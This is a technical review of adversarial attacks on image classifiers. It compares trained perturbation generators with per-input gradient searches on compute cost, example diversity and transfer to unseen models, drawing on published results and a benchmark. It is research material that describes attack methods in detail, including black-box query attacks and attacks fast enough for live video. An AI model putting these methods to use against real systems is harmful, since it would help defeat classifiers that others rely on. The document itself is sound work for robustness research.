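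MI-FGSM was nearly eight times as fast as PGD in this test. Momentum slightly increases the work in each step, so the two attacks presumably used different numbers of steps. The times in the table therefore reflect the attacks' settings as well as the methods themselves.

Chen and colleagues, who devised DiffAttack, measured how long several attacks took on one image of 224 by 224 pixels, and how much memory they used:

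| Attack | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| BIA, a trained generator | 0.01 s | 242 MB |
| MI-FGSM, 10 steps | 0.2 s | 302 MB |
| S²I-FGSM, 10 steps with 20 inner iterations each | 5.5 s | 305 MB |
| DiffAttack, 30 iterations | 29.9 s | 14,083 MB |
| PerC-AL, 1,000 steps | 44.8 s | 197 MB |

A test set of 1,000 images therefore takes about 10 seconds with BIA, just over three minutes with MI-FGSM and more than eight hours with DiffAttack. The running time of a pixel-based search depends so much on its settings that the slowest attack in the table, PerC-AL, uses no generative model.

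Pixel-based searches may come to need less computation. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) notes that a search of $T$ steps runs the whole model $T$ times, and finds considerable redundancy between successive steps. If a search could skip half of this work without weakening the attack, a generator would have to be used on at least twice as many inputs before it saved computation overall.

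### The cost of diffusion models

DiffAttack took about one second per iteration, compared with 0.02 seconds for a step of MI-FGSM, because each iteration includes denoising. An attack that uses a ready-made diffusion model can therefore be far slower than a short gradient attack. *Dual-Flow* is amortised, so it needs no search after training, but it still takes 12 steps with Stable Diffusion for each image.

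Newer methods can avoid much of the running time. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) compares its ScorePGD method with DiffPGD, an earlier attack that applies gradient steps during denoising. For a 256-by-256 image and 50 iterations, DiffPGD took about 23 seconds and ScorePGD about 2. At 512 by 512, the times were about 50 and 3.1 seconds. Two seconds is still long for an attack on a single image, but with only 10 iterations, ScorePGD took about 0.4 seconds.

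*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) leaves out denoising. It uses only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which converts images into latents and back, and optimises the latent for 150 steps. Each step averages the loss over four randomly resized and cropped copies of the image, so each image needs 600 passes through the surrogate classifier and 150 through the decoder. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the attack's average success rate over nine classifiers was 89.9%, compared with 51.1% for DiffAttack. The compute-heavy denoising steps are evidently not necessary for a strong attack in latent space. But 600 passes per image is still a lot. By the simple estimate, a generator that took as much compute to train as Baluja and Fischer's would match this attack's total compute after about 213 images.

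Collins and colleagues concede that their diffusion attack, NatADiff, takes substantially longer than the alternatives they timed, including DiffAttack and AutoAttack. They argue that the extra time is worthwhile because the examples transfer better and are more resistant to defences that remove perturbations.

A black-box attacker may care more about the number of queries than about running time, because the model's owner can charge for queries or notice an unusual number of them. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind DiffAttack, use the target model's output probabilities to steer the denoising. Their basic attack needs 720 queries per image. AdvGAN's dynamic black-box version queries the target during training but not afterwards. If its training took 100,000 queries, it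 would use fewer queries in total than the 720-query attack for 139 or more images.

### Costs that recur

The break-even number applies to each generator separately, so an attacker who needs many generators may never reach it. *Everywhere Attack* is a per-input method that attacks the whole image and nine of its blocks at each of 200 steps, which comes to 2,000 passes per image. Compared with this method, a generator that took as much computation to train as Baluja and Fischer's would break even after only 64 images. But TTP would need 4,000 generators to cover four surrogates and all of ImageNet's labels.

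In a test with 1,000 images and random target labels, each of these generators would be used for one image on average. Training them all would take 512 million passes, even if each needed no more training than Baluja and Fischer's, compared with 8 million for the searches.

Generators that accept many target labels need less training, but their attacks are often somewhat weaker. In *Everywhere Attack*'s comparison on ten labels, TTP succeeded on 59.8% of attempts against other models, while C-GSP, which uses a single network for all labels, succeeded on 47.3%.

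A change to the target model can force the attacker to train again. Baluja and Fischer trained a set of generators against one digit classifier and fooled it 82.5% of the time. Against a second classifier, with the same architecture but different starting parameters, the same generators succeeded only 15.7% of the time. If an owner retrains a model from scratch every month, an attacker's generators might therefore become nearly useless each time. Each generator would then have to save at least as much computation within a month as its training used. The attacker could save some time by continuing from the old generator's parameters. A per-input search with access to the new model needs no retraining because it uses the new model's gradients directly.

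The formula leaves out the training data a generator needs. Baluja and Fischer needed about a tenth of ImageNet's training set for each network. It is easy to collect that many photographs of everyday objects, but not that many medical scans. An attacker with only a few suitable images may have to run a separate optimisation for each one, however long that takes.

The memory figures for BIA cover only the use of a finished generator. During training, the attacker has to hold the generator, the classifier and the intermediate results for a whole batch of images in memory. Storage also grows with the number of generators, and *Everywhere Attack* calls the training time and storage prohibitive when there are many target labels.

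Someone else may already have trained the generator. Chen and colleagues downloaded BIA's trained generator for VGG-19, so they did no training themselves and the generator took less computation than per-input optimisation from the first image. For GAP, they found no published parameters and had to train four generators themselves. A downloaded generator is useful only if it matches the surrogate, target label and budget that the attacker wants.

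### Which workloads favour each approach

For a single test of 1,000 images, a short gradient search almost always takes less computation than training a generator. Ten steps per image require 10,000 passes through the model, less than a tenth of the 128,000 that Baluja and Fischer used to train one network. At 300 steps per image, the search requires 300,000 passes, and which method takes less computation depends on the size of the generator and the number of trial runs. Searching is also better when target labels vary from image to image or the model changes often.

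A generator is cheaper when one model and a few target labels stay fixed while the attacker processes tens of thousands of images or more. The case is strongest when the alternative is a long search. Against FGSM, the attacker may need hundreds of thousands of images or even millions, so a generator makes little sense as a way to save time unless FGSM is too weak for the purpose. (Whether the savings carry over to adversarial training, where the model changes constantly, is a separate question.)

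Sometimes the time per image matters more than the total time. Video at 30 frames per second leaves 0.033 seconds for each frame. Chen and colleagues measured 0.01 seconds per image for BIA and 0.2 for MI-FGSM, so only BIA would be fast enough. An attacker who has to alter live video might therefore train a generator even for a clip of a few hundred frames, far below the break-even number, because the training can happen beforehand.

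## Are generated examples more diverse?

A thousand nearly identical adversarial examples are little more useful than one. Some researchers claim that trained generators produce more diverse examples than per-input searches. But "diverse" can mean at least four things, and an attack can have one kind of diversity without the others.

| Diversity | Question | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Within one input | How different are several examples made from the same photograph? | Average distance between pairs |
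| Across inputs | Does each photograph get its own pattern? | Distance between the changes that different perturbations cause in a classifier's features |
| Of wrong labels | How many different mistakes does the classifier make? | Entropy of the wrong labels |
| Of kinds of change | Does the attack use only noise, or also texture, shape and lighting? | Share of a list of failure types that the attack finds |

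For example, a universal perturbation has no diversity across inputs, but it may still push different photographs into many different wrong labels.

### Measuring diversity

For $k$ perturbations of one photograph, the average pairwise distance is

$$D=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(\delta_i,\delta_j)$$

If $d$ is the distance between pixel values, this measure is easy to compute but can be misleading. For example, if random noise moves every colour value of a 224-by-224 photograph up or down by 16/255, any two noise patterns are about 34 apart in the L2 norm. No large set of perturbations with the same L∞ budget can have a much higher average distance, so random noise scores nearly as high as possible, although it rarely fools a classifier. The measure should therefore include only successful examples. It's also better to compare the features that a classifier computes from the altered images,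 since two patterns with very different pixels may affect the classifier in the same way.

Two different photographs still have different features after an attacker adds the same pattern to both, so a test of diversity should compare how much each photograph's features changed.

The diversity of the wrong labels can be measured by their entropy, $H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of successful examples that the classifier gives label $c$. The effective number of labels is then $2^H$. If 100 examples are split evenly among four wrong labels, the effective number is 4. If 97 of them get one label and the other three each get a different one, it is about 1.2, although four labels still occur.

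Diversity in the kinds of change is the hardest to measure, because someone has to list the failure types first. If the list is noise, blur, rotation, lighting and background, an attack that finds 1,000 failures, all caused by noise, covers 20% of the types, while an attack that finds 20 failures spread over four types covers 80%.

### The evidence for ATNs

Baluja and Fischer claim "exceptional diversity of output" for their Adversarial Transformation Networks. Their evidence is a set of pictures. In one, a network darkened the lines on the tarmac around a space shuttle, a little like a zebra's stripes, and the classifier labelled the image "zebra". In another, the network added a few orange dots to a dog's face, and the image was classified as "volcano". Baluja and Fischer contrast these changes with the noise that earlier attacks add.

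Baluja and Fischer chose the pictures at random from the successful examples, so these are not just the most striking cases. But the pictures come from several networks with different architectures and four target labels, so they are weak evidence of how varied any one network's output is. Baluja and Fischer don't give a diversity score for their networks or for the earlier attacks.

Their own results also include a clear counterexample, the perturbation networks that added nearly the same pattern to every photograph. Two such networks with the same target label produced quite different patterns, so an attacker could get more variety by training more networks, but training a whole network is a lot of work for one more pattern.

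The autoencoding networks, which redraw the whole image, changed each photograph differently. Some of this variety may come from the redrawing rather than the attack. These networks blur sharp edges, which are in different places in every photograph, so even an ordinary autoencoder would leave a different pattern of errors on each one.

An ATN is deterministic, so it produces only one output for each input. To get ten examples from one digit, Baluja and Fischer used ten networks, one per target label. All ten succeeded on 28.3% of 1,000 digits. Their average success rate was 82.5%, so if their successes were independent, all nine wrong labels would work on at most about 18% of digits. Evidently some digits can easily be changed to get any label, while several networks fail on others. A per-input search can also target each label, without training a network for each.

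*Latent Adversarial Defence with Boundary-guided Generation* (2019) similarly claims that a generator working from altered features of a digit produces more diverse examples than FGSM and JSMA, two attacks that alter pixels. It describes the FGSM and JSMA examples as noisy images with repeating patterns. This comparison also seems to be based on looking at samples.

### Why a generator may ignore its noise

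A generator can produce many examples from one photograph if it takes a random code $z$ as a second input. The obvious objective is the average attack loss over photographs and codes:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_z\ \ell\big(f(x+G_\theta(x,z)),\,y\big)$$

However, this objective does not reward variety. For any one photograph, a generator maximises the average loss over $z$ by outputting the highest-loss perturbation for every code. Suppose one perturbation has a loss of 3.0 and another has a loss of 2.9. Using each half the time gives an average of 2.95, so dropping the second raises the average to 3.0. If the losses were equal, using both would give the same average as using one. Researchers call this loss of variety "mode collapse", a term from the training of GANs, whose generators may also produce only a few kinds of output.

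One remedy is to add the entropy of the generator's output to the objective, with a weight $\lambda$. In the example, with entropy measured in natural logarithms and $\lambda=0.1$, the best generator uses the stronger perturbation 73% of the time and the weaker one 27%. A larger $\lambda$ brings both shares closer to 50%, and with any positive $\lambda$ the best generator still sometimes uses the weaker perturbation.

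The other remedy is to reward the distance between two outputs. If the two perturbations are a distance of 1 apart and the stronger one has probability $p$, two random outputs are on average $2p(1-p)$ apart. With $\lambda=0.1$, the best $p$ is 75%, almost the same as with entropy. But with $\lambda$ at 0.05 or below, the best $p$ is 100%, so the generator still collapses.

A distance term also favours extremes. Suppose three equally strong perturbations lie at 0, 0.5 and 1 on a line. If the generator uses all three equally, two outputs are on average 0.44 apart. If it uses only the two at the ends equally, the average is 0.5, so the term favours two patterns over three. Entropy would favour three, but it doesn't measure how different the patterns are, so three near-copies would score just as well. Distance is much easier to use in training because it can be computed from just two outputs,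 while entropy requires the probability of each output, which most generators don't provide.

### NAG

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained a generator of universal perturbations with a distance term. Its input is a code of ten random numbers, without a photograph. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The generator turns a batch of codes into perturbations, and the attacker adds each one to a different photograph.
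2. The attacker shuffles the perturbations and adds them to the same photographs again, so that each photograph has two altered versions.
3. The target classifier labels the clean photographs. The fooling loss penalises the probability $q_c$ that it still gives to the same label $c$ after the first perturbation.
4. The diversity loss compares the classifier's output probabilities for the two altered versions.

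The total loss for one photograph is

$$L=-\log(1-q_c)-\lambda\,d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x+\delta')\big)$$

where $\delta$ and $\delta'$ are the two perturbations and $d$ is the cosine distance. The photograph is the same in both versions, so any difference between the outputs must come from the perturbations. The generator can't reduce this loss by making two patterns that look different but affect the classifier identically.

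Mopuri and colleagues measured variety by counting how many labels account for 95% of a classifier's predictions on 50,000 altered photographs. For VGG-F, a small convolutional network, the count was 257 with their perturbations and 173 with the universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. The two methods changed almost the same share of VGG-F's predictions (94.1% and 93.7%), so the extra variety did not come from a weaker attack.

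The comparison still has a weakness. The 257 comes from the average results of ten perturbations, and each may produce mostly its own few labels, so that together they cover more labels than any one does. If the 173 comes from a single perturbation, this pooling explains part of the difference. That would be real diversity within one input, but the attacker could get some of it by running the older method ten times. Mopuri and colleagues anticipate this and report that repeated runs of the older method give very similar patterns, which they illustrate with pictures.

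They also varied the weight $\lambda$ in an attack on ResNet-50:

| Weight of the diversity loss | Share of labels changed | Labels covering 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

In this test, putting more weight on the diversity loss produced more labels but lowered the fooling rate. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), by contrast, describes the loss as a way to increase the fooling rate.

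The label count probably exaggerates the gain, because it includes photographs whose label did not change. With 1,000 equally common categories, a perfect classifier under no attack would need 950 labels to cover 95% of its answers. The share of unchanged labels was 11% at the smallest weight and 24% at the largest, which may account for some of the increase in the label count from 253 to 348. Counting only the wrong labels would avoid the problem.

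Mopuri and colleagues made some design choices by visual inspection. They tried codes of 10, 50 and 100 numbers and found very similar fooling rates, but they thought the patterns from the shortest code looked most varied. They also chose to compare output probabilities rather than features from earlier layers because the resulting patterns looked more varied.

NAG provides many perturbations for any photograph, but each one is universal.

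### The Attentive-Diversity Attack

In *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022) give their generator the photograph and a code of 16 random numbers. They warn that the generator may learn to ignore the code and produce only one perturbation per photograph.

Their method measures variety in what they call attention. It takes the features from the classifier's last convolutional layer and weights each channel by its influence on the score of the correct label, as Grad-CAM does. It then rescales the channels, since otherwise the generator would disturb only the few with the largest values. If $A$ is the result, and $x'_1$ and $x'_2$ are altered versions of one photograph made from codes $z_1$ and $z_2$, the diversity term is

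$$L_{\text{div}}=\frac{\|A(x'_1)-A(x'_2)\|}{\|z_1-z_2\|}$$

A generator that ignores the code scores zero. Because of the division, codes that are further apart must produce larger differences to get the same score. The generator maximises this score together with the classification loss and the distance between the attention of the altered and original photographs.

Kim and colleagues designed their method mainly for transfer, and their evidence for diversity is indirect. They plotted the features of their examples in two dimensions, and the points spread out widely. The features of examples from FIA, a per-input search that also disturbs important features, formed a dense cluster. But they describe FIA as deterministic, so it has no random code to vary. Running FIA from several random starting points would be a fairer baseline.

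They also trained classifiers on the generated examples, reasoning that more diverse examples should produce a more robust model. Adding the diversity term raised accuracy under four attacks by an average of 3.24 points. This is consistent with greater diversity, but the term may also have changed how strong the examples were. Measuring diversity directly would be more convincing, for example by comparing the average feature distance between ten examples of one photograph with and without the term.

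### Variety from per-input searches

A per-input search with random restarts produces several examples for one photograph without training. Mądry and colleagues, for example, ran PGD searches repeatedly and found that they ended far apart.

However, starting points that differ in their pixels may look almost the same to the classifier. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured this on a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. The logits of ordinary random starting points were on average only 0.38 apart. To spread them out, they draw a random weight between $-1$ and 1 for each label and take two gradient steps that increase the weighted sum of the logits:

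$$x\leftarrow\Pi\big(x+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\,w^\top Z(x))\big)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $Z$ the logits, $\eta$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection into the budget. For example, with three labels and weights of $(0.8,\,-0.5,\,0.1)$, the steps mainly raise the first logit and lower the second. Every restart uses new weights, so each one moves the classifier's output in a different direction before the actual attack begins.

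These output-diversified starting points were 6.41 apart. The same number of ordinary PGD steps produced points only 0.43 apart, presumably because PGD pushes every starting point towards the same kind of mistake.

Tashiro and colleagues then compared the two kinds of start at equal compute, running two fewer PGD steps with the new starts to offset the steps needed to generate them. With 20 restarts, the new starts lowered accuracy from 46.1% to 44.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet. Accuracy hardly changed on MNIST, and they suggest this is because the digit classifier is closer to linear, so different pixels already lead to different outputs. However, they measured distances for the starting points, and searches from different starts can still end at similar examples.

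The method can also use gradients from a surrogate model to make black-box searches more varied. On ImageNet, this made the target model's outputs about ten times as far apart as random noise did. It also cut the average number of queries by a factor of two to three for SimBA, an attack that tries random directions and keeps those that help. The surrogate has to be trained, since networks with random parameters gave no such variety.

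*NATTACK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) fits a probability distribution around one input instead of looking for a single point. The method draws 300 samples from a normal distribution, queries the target model on each, and moves the mean towards the samples that attack best. It repeats this up to 600 times, for a maximum of 180,000 queries. It can then draw any number of new examples from the fitted distribution, each of which probably fools the model.

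Li and colleagues minimise the expected value of a loss that is low for successful attacks, so their objective doesn't reward variety either. The distribution could shrink towards a single point if they also optimised its width, so they choose the width by grid search instead. Clipping the samples to the budget can still reduce variety, because nearly all of them get the same value at any pixel where the mean lies far outside the budget. A single normal distribution also covers only one region, so its samples are variations on one solution, while restarts can find several.

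NATTACK can also use a trained network. Li and colleagues trained one to predict a good starting mean from the photograph, which reduced the attack time for an ImageNet photograph from 71 to 48 seconds.

### Diversity at equal compute

None of these experiments compares the diversity of examples from a trained generator and a per-input search given the same compute. Tashiro and colleagues equalise compute, but only between two versions of a search. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues evaluates more than a hundred attacks by success rate.

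A direct test would give each attack the same photographs, perturbation budget and total compute, including training. It would compare equally large random samples of each attack's successful examples, since a larger set tends to contain more distinct labels. It would also have to report success rates, because allowing weaker examples can make an attack's output more varied.

The result would probably depend on how many photographs the attacker has. Mopuri and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 photographs, and training levelled off after about 60 rounds. With two altered versions of each photograph per round, that is about 1.2 million forward-and-backward passes through the classifier. For a single photograph, that many passes would allow 60,000 restarts of a 20-step search, enough to target every wrong label many times. For 50,000 photographs, they would allow only one search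 each, while the generator could add a hundred different perturbations to every photograph without running the classifier again.

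## Which examples work on unseen inputs and models?

An attack can generalise to new inputs, new models and new domains of data, for example from paintings to photographs. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

Unseen inputs are difficult only for attacks that reuse something learned from earlier inputs, since a per-input search starts again for each input. Generators seem to handle unseen inputs well. Naseer and colleagues trained their targeted generators, TTP, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on 49,950 others for each of ten target labels. ResNet-50, the model used in training, gave the target label 97.0% of the time.

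Finding a perturbation that works on new inputs doesn't require a training set. *Everywhere Attack* describes starting a targeted search from a plain grey image and adding the resulting perturbation to 1,000 photographs. With VGG-16, the best version made the classifier output the target label for 70.5% of them. The rate was only 25.1% with ResNet-50 and 5.0% with Inception-v3, so a generator is still more dependable.

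New models are much harder for both approaches.

### Why a search overfits its surrogate

Naseer and colleagues also used PGD to construct examples on ResNet-50, with the same ten target labels and a budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. ResNet-50 gave these examples the target label 93.7% of the time, but DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, did so 1.4% of the time.

The best perturbation for a surrogate model can be less effective on the target model than another perturbation of the same size. Suppose the surrogate's loss rises by 3 per unit of change in one direction and by 4 per unit in a second, perpendicular direction. The target's loss also rises by 3 per unit in the first direction but does not change in the second. With an L2 budget of 1, the best perturbation for the surrogate is $(0.6,\ 0.8)$, which raises the surrogate's loss by $1.8+3.2=5$ and the target's by only 1.8.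 The perturbation $(1,\ 0)$ would raise both by 3, but the search rejects it because it uses only the surrogate's loss, and 3 is less than 5.

A more thorough search can therefore produce examples that transfer worse. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten-step I-FGSM did far better than single-step FGSM on the surrogate, but on VGG-16 it succeeded only 36.5% of the time, compared with 54.6% for FGSM. The benchmark's averages understate this effect because they include the surrogate. FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7% over all thirteen models, but 28.7% and 21.7% when the surrogate is excluded.

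Training a generator on many photographs may reduce overfitting. If the second slope in the example is $+4$ for half the photographs and $-4$ for the other half, the best single perturbation for all of them is $(1,\ 0)$, which is the one that transfers. A generator that takes the photograph as input could learn which sign applies, but a pattern that works on every photograph is easier to learn. Such a pattern is also more likely to resemble the target category, which other classifiers have learned to recognise.

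This removes only quirks that vary between photographs. If the second slope is $+4$ for every photograph, the generator will exploit it just as the search does.

Baluja and Fischer trained ATNs on many digits but against a single classifier, and the ATNs overfit badly to that classifier. Their success rate fell from 82.5% on it to 15.7% on a classifier that differed only in its starting parameters. On three classifiers with other architectures, the rate was between 7.7% and 28.9%.

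Baluja and Fischer then trained ATNs against three classifiers at once. At the same setting of $\beta$, the weight on staying close to the original image, success on the two unseen classifiers was 34.7% and 64.1%, up from 15.7% and 28.9%. The extra classifiers may not account for all of this improvement. Baluja and Fischer attribute both sets of results to the same ATN design, but 82.5% matches a different design elsewhere in their results. Doubling $\beta$ lowered success on all three training classifiers but raised it to 37.9% and 70.2% on the unseen ones. Evidently, some of the success gained from larger changes was specific to the training classifiers.

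The ATN loss may also partly explain the poor transfer to other classifiers. It sets the target class's probability at only 1.5 times the next highest, so a slightly different classifier can easily reverse their order.

Averaging over models also helps on ImageNet. When Naseer and colleagues trained TTP against four ResNets instead of one, its success rate on DenseNet-121 rose from 81.6% to 94.4%.

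### How per-input attacks reduce overfitting

Per-input attacks can also average over something other than photographs. The simplest method is momentum, which averages over steps. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of gradients and moves in the direction of its sign:

$$g_{k+1}=\mu\,g_k+\frac{\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^{(k)}),y)}{\|\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x^{(k)}),y)\|_1}$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the old total remains. The division scales every gradient so that the absolute values of its components sum to 1. If two successive gradients are $(1,\ 3)$ and $(1,-3)$, they become $(0.25,\ 0.75)$ and $(0.25,-0.75)$. With $\mu=1$ their total is $(0.5,\ 0)$, because the components that change direction cancel out. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the average success rate from 27.7% to 38.3%.

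VMI-FGSM, which also corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, averaged 52.7%. Several later gradient-based attacks did worse, and Wang and colleagues consider this a sign that the papers introducing those attacks made unfair comparisons.

Another approach is to alter the image randomly before the surrogate sees it:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\ \ell\big(f(\tau(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

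Here $\tau$ is a random transformation. DIM, the first well-known attack of this kind, resizes the image and pads it back to its original size. A classifier that receives a resized image behaves a little like a different classifier, so averaging over transformations can substitute for averaging over models and takes less computation. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions fails after resizing, so the search has to find one that still works.

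DIM averaged 49.6% in the benchmark. BSR, which cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them, averaged 74.0%. OPS, which combines many transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial example, had the highest average of all, at 91.2%.

The choice of transformation also affects which models the attack can fool. TIM smooths the gradient so that the perturbation still works when the image shifts. Its average success rate of 38.8% is barely higher than MI-FGSM's, but it succeeded on 32.3% of images against DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM. TIM did worse than MI-FGSM against Swin, an undefended transformer, at 19.0% compared with 28.1%.

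A third group of attacks looks for flat optima, places where the loss stays high if the image changes slightly. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of 3.0 that falls to 0.5 a short distance away, and a broad peak of 2.5 that falls only to 2.3. An ordinary search prefers the narrow peak. If the target model's loss has a similar shape but its peaks are slightly displaced, the broad peak is the better choice. RAP builds this into its objective:

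$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_n}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta+n),\,y\big)$$

The inner search is for the small change $n$ that most reduces the loss, so the narrow peak scores 0.5 and the broad one 2.3. RAP averaged 53.6% in the benchmark. MEF, which estimates the worst case by sampling the image's neighbourhood, averaged 77.5%, the best of the gradient-based attacks.

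The attacker can also change the surrogate. Running MI-FGSM on four convolutional networks together raised its success on ViT from 14.5% to 32.2% and on Swin from 28.1% to 65.3%, but every step then needs gradients from all four models. DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before the search, averaged 86.4% success. Like a generator, it needs training data and a training stage, but the attacker can reuse the fine-tuned surrogate for any input or target label.

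Surrogates with light adversarial training often help too. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, switching to such a surrogate raised one targeted attack's success rate on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 26.1% but lowered it on VGG-16 from 61.9% to 55.9%.

None of these techniques is exclusive to per-input attacks. TTP, for example, trains on randomly altered copies of each photograph.

### The dispute over targeted attacks

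The strongest early case for generators came from targeted attacks. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Naseer and colleagues reported these success rates:

| Attack | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, per input | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| DIM, per input | 9.1% | 15.5% |
| Po-TRIP, per input | 12.0% | 19.4% |
| GAP, generator | 58.5% | 71.7% |
| CDA, generator | 64.6% | 73.6% |
| TTP, generator | 78.2% | 81.6% |

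They concluded that generators are far better than per-input searches at targeted transfer. Their explanation was that a per-input search follows one model's scores for one image, while TTP learns what the whole target category looks like to a classifier.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, offer another explanation for weak per-input results. They found that simple attacks, which need neither extra data nor training, can transfer surprisingly well even when the attacker chooses the target label. They argue that researchers had overlooked this because they usually stopped the search after a few steps, long before it converged. In the comparison above, Naseer and colleagues ran the earlier attacks with the default settings from the original papers, which may have allowed too few steps for targeted attacks.

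*On Success and Simplicity* also recommends a simpler loss, the negative of the target label's logit, $-Z_t$. The slope of cross-entropy with respect to $Z_t$ has size $1-p_t$, where $p_t$ is the target's probability, so it shrinks from 0.5 when $p_t$ is 0.5 to 0.01 when $p_t$ is 0.99. The slope of the logit loss always has size 1.

An attack with momentum adds gradients together, and if it doesn't rescale them first, the late ones are too small to change the total. The search then keeps moving in nearly the same direction however long it runs, even if each step uses only the sign of the total.

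Longer searches did much better in later tests. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* reports 200-step searches that combine momentum with random resizing and gradient smoothing. Examples built on ResNet-50 succeeded against DenseNet-121 44.9% of the time with cross-entropy loss and 70.0% with the logit loss. The best per-input result in Naseer and colleagues' test was 19.4%. The difference is large, but the tests used different images and target labels, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

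The number of steps and the loss are only part of the explanation, though. Wang and colleagues ran the logit attack for 300 steps, apparently without the random transformations, and it succeeded on only 22.8% of images against VGG-16. The version with transformations had reached 61.9% on the same architecture.

*Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares improved searches directly with generators. Its method, AaF, runs an ordinary attack for 160 steps, then ten fine-tuning steps that strengthen the surrogate's internal features for the target label and weaken those for the original label. The fine-tuning steps tend to circle the edge of a flat region, so AaF averages the images from these steps, giving later ones more weight, to get closer to the centre.

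| Attack from ResNet-50 | Budget | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit loss with AaF | 8 | 2.7% | 44.8% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| TTP | 8 | 5.7% | 38.6% | 44.2% | 29.5% |
| C-GSP | 8 | 0.4% | 8.3% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| Logit loss with AaF | 16 | 23.2% | 78.8% | 75.2% | 59.1% |
| TTP | 16 | 39.8% | 79.5% | 75.4% | 64.9% |
| C-GSP | 16 | 30.1% | 67.5% | 57.0% | 51.5% |

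At a budget of 16, TTP's lead comes almost entirely from Inception-v3. On the other two models, the search is within a percentage point of TTP. At a budget of 8, the search is slightly ahead on average, although TTP still does better on Inception-v3.

The paper argues that generators depend on recognisable patterns. If so, their patterns for the target category may be too faint at half the strength, while a search can apply a small perturbation to whichever pixels matter most in a particular photograph. C-GSP's results fit this explanation well, because it lost almost nine tenths of its success rate. But TTP kept 45% of its success rate, much closer to the 52% that the search kept.

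The test setup may also have put TTP at a disadvantage. The researchers downloaded ten finished generators and do not mention retraining them for the smaller budget. Suppose a generator would change three colour values by 16, 12 and 4. Clipping to a budget of 8 turns these changes into 8, 8 and 4, which removes the difference between the first two. A search run at a budget of 8 optimises its values under that limit. Finding out whether small budgets are inherently bad for generators would require training them at each budget.

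In 2025, *Everywhere Attack* reported that per-input optimisation clearly outperformed generative methods at a budget of 16. The paper argues that targeted attacks often fail to transfer because classifiers rely on different parts of the image to detect the target category. An attack may, in effect, place a monkey in the lower left of a picture when another classifier responds to monkeys in the lower right. The method attacks blocks of the image separately, which is meant to put the target in many places at once.

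To test this explanation, the researchers measured how much of another model's area of attention overlapped with the surrogate's. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target, the overlap rose from 38% to 65%.

They added this technique to six per-input attacks and compared them with the generators on four models. TTP averaged 59.8%. Five of the six attacks did worse, with averages between 40.2% and 57.9%, but the sixth, CFM, averaged 75.5%. CFM needs no training, but it does use some extra data because it mixes features from other images into the surrogate's calculations during the search. A per-input attack can therefore beat TTP on unseen models, but the only one that did so here required a lot of computation.

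### The 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested all their attacks on the same 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255. The thirteen models comprise ResNet-50, which is the default surrogate, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. Grouping the results by type of model shows where each approach does well:

| Untargeted attack | Other convolutional networks | Transformers | Defences | All thirteen |
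|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, per input | 29.3% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM, per input | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| MEF, per input | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS, per input | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
| DSVA, generator | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| CDA, generator | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| LTP, generator | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |

LTP trains its generator to push the altered image's features in a chosen classifier away from the original's. The 2025 paper *NAT* observes that most of the recent generator attacks use a version of this idea, with features from a particular middle layer.

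On convolutional networks, LTP did better than any other attack in the table. It fell behind on transformers, mainly because it fooled ViT on only 53.5% of images, compared with 90.6% for OPS. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM have the limited transfer to very different architectures that *NAT* attributes to per-input attacks, but the strongest per-input attacks now transfer better.

A generator like LTP transfers far better than a basic search and slightly worse than the best searches, but the methods compared didn't use equal compute or data. Searches that average over transformed copies of the input compute many gradients in each of their ten steps, while the generators had a training set and a training stage. A high average for OPS therefore doesn't show that searches transfer better for the same compute and data.

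The methods may also have used different surrogates. DSVA trains its generator on features from two self-supervised transformers rather than on ResNet-50. Two other generators, GE-AdvGAN and the Attentive-Diversity Attack, fooled VGG-16 about 90% of the time and ResNet-50 only about 70% of the time, which would be strange if they had been trained on the same ResNet-50.

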